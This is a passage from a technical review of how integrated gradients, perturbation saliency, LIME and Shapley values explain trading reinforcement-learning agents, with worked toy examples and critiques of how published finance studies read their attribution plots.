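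average squared gradient / (π² × variance of the output)

An input with a very small average squared gradient therefore contributes little, but an input with a large one may also contribute little. For example, the term 0.01 × sin(1000*x*) has a gradient that reaches 10, but it can never move the output by more than 0.02. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly non-linear models, a ranking by gradients can differ greatly from a ranking by variance. Market data also violate the assumption that inputs are independent, because prices, volumes and volatility move together.

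An input's importance can also be measured by its effect on results. *Deep Learning, Predictability, and Optimal Portfolio Returns* (2020) ranks each predictor by how far the portfolio's Sharpe ratio falls without it. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. If removing a predictor lowers the ratio from 1.0 to 0.9, that predictor gets a score of 10. An input with a large gradient could score close to zero, either because the network was responding to noise or because another input carried the same information.

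A small norm is not evidence of safety either. The toy agent places the largest order it can at a point where its norm is zero. An agent with a fault that made it sell its whole portfolio in every state would have a norm of zero everywhere. A well-designed agent may need a steep gradient in some states, such as when it must cut its position quickly as losses approach a limit. The danger of an order depends on its size, the market's capacity to absorb it and the firm's limits, none of which a gradient norm measures.

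### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path. The analyst picks a baseline *x′*, a reference state against which to compare the actual state *x*, and moves from one to the other in a straight line. The integrated gradient for input *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

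where *F* is the model's output and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual state. In words, the method averages the input's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance the input has moved.

For the toy policy at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs rise together, and the sum 1.2*α* reaches the cap when *α* is 5/6. The gradient is (0.8, 0.4) up to that point and (0, 0) after it. Urgency therefore gets 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.667 and cheapness gets 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.333. Their sum, 1, equals the difference between the order at (1, 1) and the order at (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for every baseline.

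The baseline could instead be (1, 0), a state in which the deadline has arrived and the price is at the expensive end of its range. Urgency is the same in the baseline and the state being explained, so its attribution is 0. The output starts at 0.8 and reaches the cap halfway along the path, so cheapness gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This reverses the ranking, although the agent, the state being explained and the order are unchanged.

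| Baseline (*u*, *g*) | Order at the baseline | Urgency | Cheapness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.4 |

All four rows are correct. The attribution explains why the agent bought everything instead of nothing if the baseline is (0, 0), or instead of 80% if the baseline is (1, 0).

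With a real network, the software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and to use more steps if they do not. For the toy policy with the (0, 0) baseline, 20 steps give attributions of (0.64, 0.32), a total of 0.96, while three steps give a total of only 0.8. The check catches errors in the arithmetic but not an unsuitable baseline, since every row of the table passes it.

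Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. One axiom is that if the actual state and the baseline differ in a single input and give different outputs, that input must receive a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this at the toy policy's cap. Another axiom is that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions, even if their internal arithmetic differs. A family of methods that follow a path from baseline to input satisfies these axioms, but integrated gradients is the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions.

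The axioms do not determine which baseline to use, and the method does not describe how inputs interact, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent buys either the number of shares it still needs or the number on offer, whichever is smaller, and that it needs three when one is on offer. With zero as the baseline for both inputs, integrated gradients attributes the whole purchase to the number on offer and none to the agent's need, even though the agent would have bought nothing if it had needed nothing.

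### Baselines for prices, returns and inventory

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using as the baseline a black image, which contains no signal and gives an output near zero. Market data have no equivalent, but Shrikumar and colleagues' more general rule is to ask what one wants to measure differences against. For a trading agent, the answer depends on the input.

A price of zero is a poor baseline because it does not appear in the ordinary market data used to train an agent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the path from such a baseline starts among inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. The attribution then partly reflects how the network behaves in market conditions that cannot occur. For an execution agent, the price when the client's order arrived is a more natural baseline. Espana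 and colleagues already used a reward that compares every purchase with the midpoint price at the start.

Zero is more reasonable for a return, because it means that the price did not change. A zero return is unremarkable for one stock on one day, but no market has ever had fifty days of zero returns on thirty stocks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about averages, because the separate means of a system's many variables can combine into a state that never occurs.

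That study also tested integrated gradients on the Lorenz system, a small set of equations related to atmospheric convection, with the mean state as the baseline. All the variables appeared to matter little when the system was near the centre of its range. The formula makes this likely because it multiplies each input's average gradient by the input's distance from its baseline value. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains that the inputs farthest from their baseline values get the most weight. If the baseline were average market conditions, a portfolio agent's attributions would tend to be small on an average day, however large its positions.

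Zero inventory is a meaningful baseline for a market maker because price moves cannot hurt the firm when it holds no position. For an execution agent, zero shares left to buy means that the purchase is over and there is no decision to explain. A better baseline might be the number of shares that an even schedule would have left at the same moment. The attribution to shares left would then measure the effect of being ahead of or behind schedule. Time would get zero attribution because it would be the same in both states, and a reader who did not know the baseline could easily misinterpret that zero.

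Many implementations use an all-zero baseline by default, and rescaling the inputs can change what the zeros represent. Espana and colleagues rescaled time and remaining quantity to run from −1 to 1 and converted prices and volumes to z-scores. Assuming that −1 and 1 represent an empty and a full order, an all-zero baseline for their network would mean 300 seconds elapsed, 12.5 shares left, an average price and average volumes. That is a fairly sensible comparison, though the agent can never have 12.5 shares left.

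Expected gradients, one of the methods reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), aims to reduce the dependence on a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. Averaging the toy policy's results for (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives (0.333, 0.267), which again puts urgency slightly ahead. A different mix of baselines would change these figures, so the analyst still has to choose which set of states to use. A firm that tells a client that urgency accounted for two thirds of an order should therefore also state the baseline, or the data from which it drew its baselines.

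### Does the execution agent follow a schedule?

Espana and colleagues used gradients to support a claim about how their agent trades. In tests, the agent had beaten both the even schedule and the best of their other fixed rules. That rule bought half the volume on offer at every second decision and earned an average reward of −0.342, compared with −0.259 for the agent. The table shows the absolute gradient of each action's Q-value, averaged over decisions stored during training.

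| Input | Buy nothing | Buy half the volume | Buy all the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity left to buy | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Best offer price | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Volume on offer | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Bid volume | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

They conclude that the policy is "tactical and adaptive rather than schedule-driven" because the scores for time are low and fall further for larger purchases. They add that a SHAP analysis, available on request, gave consistent results.

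The scores are, however, evidence against a schedule in which the Q-values depend only on how far the purchase has fallen behind an even pace. Under that schedule, time left and quantity left would have equal gradients, because on scales from −1 to 1 they contribute equally to the shortfall. In the table, the score for quantity is at least four times the score for time.

Other schedules could go undetected, because the quantity left also shows how far the order has progressed. For example, an agent that always buys a fifth of the quantity left would begin a 10,000-share purchase with orders of 2,000, 1,600 and 1,280. The whole sequence is known in advance, so the agent is entirely schedule-driven. But the gradient of its order size is zero with respect to time and 0.2 with respect to the quantity left.

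Averages can also hide what happens near the deadline, and late decisions probably had little weight in these. Training involved about 6.24 million decisions in 500,000 practice runs, or 12 to 13 per run. That is roughly half the number that fit into 600 seconds, so most purchases evidently finished early. Suppose the gradient for time were 1.0 in the 4% of sampled states nearest the deadline and 0.03 in the rest. The average would be about 0.07, in line with the published scores, even though time would be the strongest influence in the states where the penalty for unbought shares is closest. Plots of the agent's Q-values show that, for any given quantity left to buy, they fall as time runs out and are lowest at the deadline. A separate average for each stage of the purchase would show whether the gradient for time rises near the deadline.

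The choice of output is also a problem, because Espana and colleagues differentiated individual Q-values, which forecast reward, but drew a conclusion about how the agent selects actions. The scores for price are almost identical across the three actions, as they would be if a higher price lowered all the Q-values by the same amount and left the decision unchanged. The scores for time vary most between actions, relative to their size. Averages of absolute values can't establish whether time affects the choice more than price does, but the gradients of the differences between Q-values could.

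Even the ranking of the top two inputs depends on the scale. In the table, one unit of quantity is half the order, whereas one unit of price is one standard deviation. If the quantity left were equally likely to take any value in its range, standardizing it would reduce its score from 0.40 to about 0.23, well below the price's 0.34. Standardizing time would lower its scores too, so it would not strengthen the case for a schedule.

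The volumes show most clearly that a low-scoring input can still matter. They scored no more than 0.07 in any version of the agent. Yet among the agents that could buy only nothing or everything on offer, the one given both volumes beat the even schedule, while the one given neither did worse than it. A developer who discarded the low-scoring inputs would have lost that advantage. A plausible reason is that the volume on offer is occasionally enormous, as Espana and colleagues note, and an agent that can see it can buy a large quantity at once. Such an input can have a small gradient most of the time and still be valuable on a few occasions.

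In the version of the agent without either volume input, the score of time for the action of buying nothing was 0.19, almost twice its value in the full agent. The importance of time in such a table therefore seems to depend on which other inputs the network has, although some of the change could be chance variation between training runs.

Espana and colleagues are probably right that the agent adapts rather than following a fixed timetable, but its behaviour is better evidence for this than the table of gradients, which adds little to their case. The agent's average path is close to a straight line for most of the window, much like an even schedule, but individual purchases took very different lengths of time. The spacing between trades also varied widely, even among purchases of the same length. The fixed rules that buy a share of the volume on offer finished at much more regular times,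 so fluctuating volumes alone do not explain the variation.

### An early portfolio study

Researchers who apply gradient methods to trading agents do not always test whether the explanations are faithful. *Explainable Algorithmic Trading* (2024) turns saliency maps for a Q-value agent into images and reports that they help people understand the agent, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, Guan and Liu (2021) instead compared their agents with a model that used hindsight.

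Guan and Liu's agents divided a fund each day among the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. The inputs were four technical indicators for each stock, all calculated from past market data, and the covariances of the stocks' returns. Guan and Liu trained the agents with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, on data from January 2009 to June 2020, and tested them on data from July 2020 to the start of September 2021.

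The reference model picks the best portfolio for each day using the returns that followed. A linear regression then relates the four indicators to each stock's contribution to that portfolio. Multiplying the coefficients by the indicators' values gives one reference weight per indicator each day.

For the agents, Guan and Liu started from the integrated gradients of the Q-value, with each indicator's baseline at zero. They then rewrote the gradient as the effect of today's indicator on present and future portfolio returns, and represented that effect with the coefficients of another linear regression. They also assumed that today's value of an indicator affects its value *l* days later by *l* to the power −*α*, so that its influence fades according to a power law. An indicator's weight on day *t* becomes its value, added up over the stocks, times the expected value of

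*c*(*t*) + Σ *γˡ* *l*⁻ᵅ *c*(*t* + *l*)

where *c* is the regression coefficient, *γ* is the discount factor and the sum runs over future days. No gradient of the network is left in this formula. The network enters only through the portfolios it chose, which supply data for the regression.

Guan and Liu then correlated each agent's weights with the reference weights on every trading day. PPO's weights had an average correlation of 0.024 with the same day's reference weights (single-step) and 0.09 with the reference weights averaged over 20 days (multi-step). Four conventional machine-learning methods had the opposite pattern, with single-step correlations from 0.034 to 0.068 and multi-step correlations slightly below zero. PPO's Sharpe ratio was 2.11, compared with 2.0 for the Dow index and 1.53 for the best conventional method. Guan and Liu concluded that the agents traded better because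 they predicted better over several steps.

The figures only weakly support this conclusion. A correlation of 0.09 is close to zero, and each day's correlation is calculated from only four pairs of numbers. The formula for the agents' weights also includes future coefficients, while the one for the conventional methods uses only the current day's. That difference alone could bring the agents' weights closer to a 20-day average. The link with performance is also inconsistent, since the random forest had a higher multi-step correlation than the decision tree and the linear regression but a lower Sharpe ratio than either. PPO's lead over the index, 0.11 in 14 months, could easily be luck.

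Stronger correlations would not have shown that the explanations were faithful, because the reference describes an ideal portfolio, not the agent's network. If an agent had learned to ignore three of the four indicators, a faithful attribution would give those three zero weight and might correlate poorly with a reference that used all four. An unfaithful attribution that resembled the reference would score better. To test faithfulness, Guan and Liu would have had to change an indicator, run the network again and check whether the portfolio moved as the attribution predicted.

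## Replacing inputs: perturbation saliency, LIME and Shapley values

Perturbation saliency, LIME and Shapley values are a more direct way to find out what each input contributed. The analyst replaces one or more inputs with other values, runs the network again, and converts the changes in output into one number per input. None of these methods needs the network's weights, so a firm can apply them to an agent it bought from a vendor, provided it can submit its own states and read the outputs.

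These methods can change an input by a large amount, so they can detect effects that a gradient misses. At the toy policy's cap, a slight change in urgency leaves the order unchanged, but setting urgency to zero cuts the order from all the remaining shares to 40% of them. The analyst still has to choose the replacement, which affects the results as much as the baseline affects integrated gradients.

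### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play video games and found gradient maps of them hard to interpret. Their alternative blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network on the altered image and compares the outputs with the original ones. The saliency of the patch is

½ × sum of the squared changes in the action scores

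where the action scores are the numbers that the network converts into a probability for each action. Repeating this across the screen gives a map. A second map shows how much each blur changes the agent's estimate of future reward. They chose a blur because it removes information while adding little. A grey square would add edges to the picture, and the network might respond to those.

In the tennis-like game Pong, Greydanus and colleagues' agent often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. As the agent set up this shot, the saliency map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's paddle, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against one predictable opponent. An execution agent could overfit to a market simulator in the same way.

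Later methods changed how the analyst alters the image or scores the result. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four of them, including RISE, which covers the image with random masks, and SARFA, which can use any kind of replacement but scores the replacement's effect differently.

Nobody can blur a single price, so the analyst of a trading agent has to substitute another number, such as zero or the average. For the toy policy at *u* = 1 and *g* = 1, the choice decides whether cheapness matters at all:

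| Replacement value | Fall in the order when urgency changes | Fall in the order when cheapness changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

With zero as the replacement, the two effects add up to 0.8, although replacing both inputs together would cut the order by 1. The gap can be much larger for an agent that buys everything if the deadline is close or the price is low. When both are true, replacing either input alone has no effect, so both score zero, even though the agent would have bought nothing if neither had been true.

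SARFA, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced, discounts inputs that change every Q-value but not the choice between actions, as the price did in the earlier execution example. In chess, removing the queen makes almost every move look worse, so earlier methods highlighted the queen even when it had no part in the move they were explaining. SARFA scores an input in three steps:

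1. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Record how far the chosen action's share falls when the input changes, Δ*p*.
2. Leave out the chosen action and measure how much the shares of the other actions shift among themselves. Call this *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and set *K* = 1 / (1 + *D*).
3. Combine the two as 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*), which is high only if both *K* and Δ*p* are high.

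In the execution example, the Q-values for buying nothing, half and all were −0.30, −0.28 and −0.33. Lowering all three by the same amount does not change the shares, so the price correctly gets a score of zero.

The score also depends on the units of the reward. Suppose replacing the volume on offer lowers the Q-value of buying half to −0.40 and leaves the other Q-values unchanged. The agent would now buy nothing, so the volume was decisive, but the volume's score is only about 0.05. If the developer had measured rewards in hundredths, making every Q-value 100 times larger, the score would be 0.93, even though the agent would place the same orders. Anyone using SARFA on a trading agent would need to choose the scale of the Q-values first.

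Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, each of whom saw 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% of puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map, but only 41% with a map from Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with a map from another earlier method. A badly focused map can evidently be worse than no map. The experiment measured how useful the maps were to players, not how faithful they were to the chess program.

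### LIME's local line

LIME approximates the network near a given state with a simple model, usually a linear one. It runs the network on many altered copies of the state and fits the model to the outputs, normally giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attribution.

The answer depends on how far from the original the copies lie. For the toy policy at (1, 1), suppose the analyst draws both inputs evenly from a range that ends at 1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, weights all the copies equally:

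| Range for both inputs | Coefficient of urgency | Coefficient of cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

In the narrowest range every copy is at the cap, so LIME gives the same zeros as the gradient. In the widest range most copies are below the cap, and the coefficients are close to the 0.8 and 0.4 in the policy's formula. These coefficients describe the policy as a whole better than they describe this order.

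The analyst can check how well the line fits the sampled outputs. A poor fit is a good reason to distrust the coefficients, but a good fit is less informative, because the line fits perfectly in the narrowest range, where it attributes the order to none of the inputs. The coefficients are also slopes, so they do not add up to the size of the order, and "urgency accounted for 65% of the purchase" would be a misreading of the table.

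### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. To apply it to a model, the analyst treats the inputs as the participants and the output as the proceeds. The analyst sets every input to its replacement value, then restores the actual values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in output. Because this credit depends on the order in which the inputs are restored, an input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

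The toy policy has only two orders. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the actual state, they give:

| Restored first | Credit to urgency | Credit to cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheapness | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Integrated gradients gave 0.667 and 0.333 with the same baseline. Both pairs add up to 1, the full change in the order, but they divide the effect of the cap differently. Without the cap, urgency would contribute 0.8 and cheapness 0.4, a total of 1.2, so the cap removes 0.2. Shapley values subtract 0.1 from each contribution, while integrated gradients subtract an amount proportional to each contribution. The policy's formula gives no reason to prefer either division.

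Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ widely. When the earlier agent needed three shares and only one was on offer, integrated gradients attributed its whole purchase to the number on offer. With the same baseline of zero, the Shapley values are one half for each input. Restoring either input alone leaves the purchase at zero, so the input restored second gets all the credit, and Shapley values average over the two possible orders.

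For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* and *i*) − *v*(*C*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *C* of the other inputs, |*C*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v* is the output when only those inputs have their actual values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *C* come before *i*.

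Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out the four conditions that only this formula satisfies:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the output with all inputs restored and the output with none.
- Two inputs that always make the same difference get equal credit.
- An input that never makes a difference gets none.
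- If a policy is a mixture of two others, its attributions are the same mixture of theirs.

These conditions determine how to divide the output once *v* is defined for every group of inputs, but they don't define *v*. Defining it is difficult because a network can't run with an input missing. Beechey and colleagues considered training a new agent on fewer inputs, but that agent could follow a quite different policy. They also considered using a special value to mark an input as missing, but an ordinary network hasn't learned what that value means.

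SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, usually fills in missing inputs with values from a sample of past states and averages the resulting outputs. If every combination of urgency and cheapness is equally likely, the toy agent buys about 60% of its remaining shares on average. Its Shapley values at (1, 1) are then 0.29 for urgency and 0.11 for cheapness. They are smaller than 0.7 and 0.3 because they measure the difference from the 60% average rather than from zero.

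### Estimating Shapley values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every group of inputs. There are four groups for the toy policy, 32 for Espana and colleagues' five inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs, and more than 10⁴² for the 142 inputs of Nasdaq's model. For each group, the software may also have to average over many replacement values.

Most software therefore estimates Shapley values. The simplest method draws random orders, restores the inputs one at a time in each order, and averages the change in output from restoring each input. In the toy policy, urgency contributes either 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the order, so the average over 100 random orders would typically be within about 0.01 of the true 0.7.

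The kernel method, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead evaluates a sample of groups and fits a weighted linear regression in which each input is either present or absent. It resembles LIME, but its weights make the regression coefficients estimates of Shapley values. Taking more samples reduces the random error of either method but doesn't correct for unsuitable replacement values.

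### When prices move together

Correlated inputs make it harder to choose replacement values. For example, two policies might take a stock's opening and closing prices as inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1. One orders a fraction of the remaining shares equal to the closing price, and the other orders a fraction equal to the average of the two prices. If the opening and closing prices always match in the data, both policies place the same order in every state that occurs.

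Suppose both prices are now 0.9 and their average in the data is 0.5. Each policy orders 0.9 of the remaining shares, compared with 0.5 on average, so its attributions must add up to 0.4.

| Policy | How the analyst replaces inputs | Credit to open | Credit to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the close only | Independently | 0 | 0.4 |
| Averages open and close | Independently | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Uses the close only | Respecting the correlation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
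| Averages open and close | Respecting the correlation | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Independent replacement draws a new opening price without regard to the close, so it shows that one of the policies ignores the open. Replacement that preserves the correlation draws only values consistent with the inputs already restored. Once the open is restored to 0.9, the close must also be 0.9, and the policy places its full order. Whichever price is restored first therefore gets the whole 0.4, and each gets 0.2 on average, even in the policy that never uses the open.

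Each version suits a different question. A risk manager who fears a fault in the feed of opening prices needs independent replacement, because such a fault would break the usual link between the prices. The fault would change the averaging policy's orders but not the other policy's. A compliance officer might want to know whether an agent's orders reflect information that the firm must not trade on. Even if the firm removes the forbidden input, the agent may get the same information from another input, and only the version that preserves correlations will show the connection.

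Replacing inputs independently can create a day on which a stock's highest price is below its lowest. As with a baseline price of zero, the attribution then partly reflects states that cannot occur. Respecting the correlation between inputs avoids impossible states but requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. This is difficult to estimate with dozens of prices, and any errors also affect the attribution.

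Beechey and colleagues mostly use replacement that preserves the correlations between inputs, though they acknowledge the case for independent replacement, which always gives a score of zero to an input the model doesn't use. If a report of Shapley values omits the replacement rule, readers can't tell whether a high score means that the network uses an input or only that the input is correlated with one it uses.

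### The action, the return and the forecast

Shapley values can divide any number among the inputs, so the analyst must also choose which number to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three for a reinforcement-learning agent: the probability that it takes a certain action, the return it then earns, and the return that it or an observer predicts. They argue that earlier studies often confused these and that none explained the return actually earned.

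Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. The direction on the sign explains why the car turns right but doesn't affect the length of the journey. The car ignores the distance on the sign, but an observer could use it to predict how long the journey will take.

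In each case, Beechey and colleagues define what happens when the agent lacks some inputs:

- For the action, they average the policy's probabilities over the states that match the remaining inputs, weighted by how often the agent visits those states.
- For the return, the agent acts on those averaged probabilities in the state in question and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
- For the forecast, they average the predicted returns over the matching states.

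A small trading example shows how much the results can differ. An agent has two inputs, price (low or high) and volume on offer (thin or deep), and all four combinations are equally likely. It buys when volume is deep and waits when volume is thin, whatever the price. It predicts a return of −0.20 when the price is low and −0.40 when it is high. In the present state, the price is high and the volume is deep, so the agent buys and gets a return of −0.40. Waiting would have returned −0.42.

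| Number to explain | With neither input | With both inputs | Credit to price | Credit to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of buying | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return earned | −0.41 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Return predicted | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

An analyst who explained the forecast would report that only price mattered, although the agent would have bought at either price. Only the row for the return earned shows that seeing the volume was worth just 0.01 to the agent, and a client might care about that more than about the other two results.

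Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of calculations doubles with each extra input, and each one averages over possible states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to approximate the values. To explain actions, one network learns to predict the policy's average behaviour when some inputs are hidden, and another learns to predict the Shapley values. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network.

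The mean squared error fell below 0.01, a typical error of less than 0.1, on a code-breaking game with eight inputs and 53 states, which is small enough for exact calculation. On the largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training stabilized after about 1.9 million updates. Nobody can calculate the exact answers for a game that large, so the accuracy of those explanations is unknown.

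They also tested whether explanations stay accurate while the agent is still learning. When the policy changed quickly, the errors rose sharply unless the explanation network received at least ten updates for every update to the agent. A firm that retrains its agent would also have to retrain the explanation network.

Trading agents observe prices and volumes that vary almost continuously, so an agent may never visit the same state twice, and its records give only a sparse picture of which states go together. Beechey and Şimşek name this as a key challenge for their method, and this work leaves it open.

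### The story about Alibaba

Published studies of trading agents mostly apply standard SHAP software and then interpret the plots. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent* (de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2024) is one of the fullest examples. It uses the PPO algorithm to train an agent that divides a fund between cash and five stocks: Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. The agent's 20 inputs were the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of each stock. It trained on data from 2015 to 2017 and traded from 2017 to 2018.

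They applied SHAP, LIME and a general measure of feature importance. Apple's closing price ranked highest overall, and opening and closing prices ranked above the day's high and low on average. In one LIME example, the agent put 21% of the fund in Apple, and Visa's high and Alibaba's close contributed most to that decision. In another, it put 16% in Adobe. An equal split between the five stocks and cash would put 16.7% in each, so the second explanation is for a difference of less than one percentage point.

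The SHAP plots also showed Alibaba's opening price from the previous day raising Apple's weight. To explain this, de la Rica Escudero and colleagues imagine an investor who recalls that good quarterly results from Alibaba had lifted technology stocks that day. They conclude that the model "understands broader market trends" and that this should reassure the investor.

Nothing in the study supports the story. The study gives no date for the results and doesn't check whether they moved Apple's shares. The agent received only prices, so it could respond to the news only through them. The previous day's opening price could reflect the news only if it came out before trading began that day. A simpler explanation is that the prices of technology stocks tend to rise and fall together. A network trained on 20 such prices can therefore weight them in many ways that work almost equally well, and Alibaba's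 open may have received a large weight by chance.

De la Rica Escudero and colleagues did not test whether their explanations were faithful. They could have changed only Alibaba's opening price and run the network again. Retraining the agent from a different random start would also have shown whether the Alibaba effect survived. If the effect vanished while performance stayed the same, the explanation based on quarterly results would be hard to defend.

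It is also unclear which model they explained. They say they interpreted the predictions of the agent's network, but they also saved its states and actions during training to "create explainability models", which suggests a surrogate. They give no figure for how closely any surrogate matched the agent. Records from training would also come from many earlier versions of the policy as well as the final one, which would complicate any explanation built from them.

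A surrogate can choose the same action as the agent in most states and still perform much worse. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained surrogates to imitate an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree matched the agent's action in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression matched it in only 73% of states but earned nearly twice the tree's return. The agreement rate counts all states equally, but a few decisions can determine the return. For a trading agent, those might be the decisions it makes in a crash, which would hardly affect an agreement rate averaged over several years.

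### What other studies read into their plots

Kumar, Vishal and Ravi (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning on Financial Stock Trading using SHAP*, trained agents to buy or sell stocks from the main Indian and US indices. Their SHAP plots divide the predicted reward among the previous 30 days, although they present the plots as explanations of the agent's actions.

They work through ten cases and report whether each trade made or lost money. The predicted reward had the wrong sign in seven of them. For Nestlé India, the agent predicted a reward of about +7,634 from selling, but the sale made a loss. Their rule compares each prediction with the average prediction instead of with zero, but they use the trade's outcome to decide whether the trader should follow the agent, and a trader would not know the outcome at the time. The plots may describe the forecasts faithfully, but they don't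 show when a forecast is bad.

Ahmadi and Godin (2025), in *Learning to Hedge Swaptions*, made better use of SHAP by applying it to their agents' hedge positions, so the attributions clearly concern the agents' actions. The agents hedge a swaption, an option to enter an interest-rate swap, by trading swaps each month. A swap is a contract that exchanges fixed interest payments for variable ones. The inputs are the level, slope and curvature of the yield curve (interest rates across different maturities), the value of the hedging portfolio and the time left.

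The study compared three agents with different training goals. The level of interest rates strongly influenced all of them. Portfolio value also strongly influenced the agent that minimised squared hedging errors and the one that minimised only shortfalls. It had less influence on the agent that minimised the average of the worst 1% of losses, for which the time left was more important. This last agent also had the narrowest range of SHAP values. A separate measurement supports that result, since the agent traded less than half as much as the one that minimised squared errors when hedging with two swaps.

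Some of Ahmadi and Godin's other conclusions are less well supported. They report that the software replaced missing inputs with random noise, but movements in the level of rates are correlated with movements in the slope (−0.63) and curvature (−0.41). Noise that ignores these correlations produces unusual yield curves, and the attributions partly reflect how the agents respond to those curves. Ahmadi and Godin also suggest that access to the portfolio's value helps their agents beat conventional hedges, which do not use it. That is plausible, but a SHAP plot shows only that the agents use the input. To test whether it helps, they would have to train agents without it and compare the hedging errors.

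*Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (Raj, 2025), whose agents adjust a portfolio as markets shift between calm and stressed, makes the boldest claim. Raj reports that SHAP ranked the Treasury-bill spread and recent volatility highest and short-term momentum low, and concludes that meaningful patterns rather than spurious correlations shaped the agent's decisions. The discussion of SHAP includes no figures. The two top-ranked inputs are also missing from Raj's description of what the agent observes, which lists only past returns and the probabilities of each market regime. The backtests are another reason for caution, because the basic agent's portfolio ends at about $1.1 trillion and an equal-weight portfolio ends at $43.

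Even a careful SHAP analysis could not support Raj's conclusion. Shapley values describe how the network's output depends on its inputs, and a network can depend just as heavily on a coincidence in its training data as on a lasting economic relationship. A researcher would have to test the agent on periods and markets outside its training data to tell the two apart.

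## How attributions are tested, and how they have failed

Few published trading studies check whether their attributions describe the network correctly. Researchers who study image classifiers and game-playing agents have made such checks since at least 2018, often on the same attribution methods. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers test whether an attribution behaves as a faithful one should. A failure is usually more informative than a pass, because each pass rules out only one way the attribution could be wrong.

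### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If an analyst replaces them with random numbers and the attribution hardly changes, the attribution can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on image classifiers, randomising the layers one by one from output to input. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised for more than 95% of the training images but could only guess for new ones. A faithful saliency map of such a network should therefore differ from that of a properly trained one.

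Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A person who saw a crisp outline of a bird would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the bird.

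Integrated gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the attribution map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution was still similar to the original. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. The formula multiplies each average gradient by the input's distance from its baseline, so the input's pattern appears in the map whatever the weights are.

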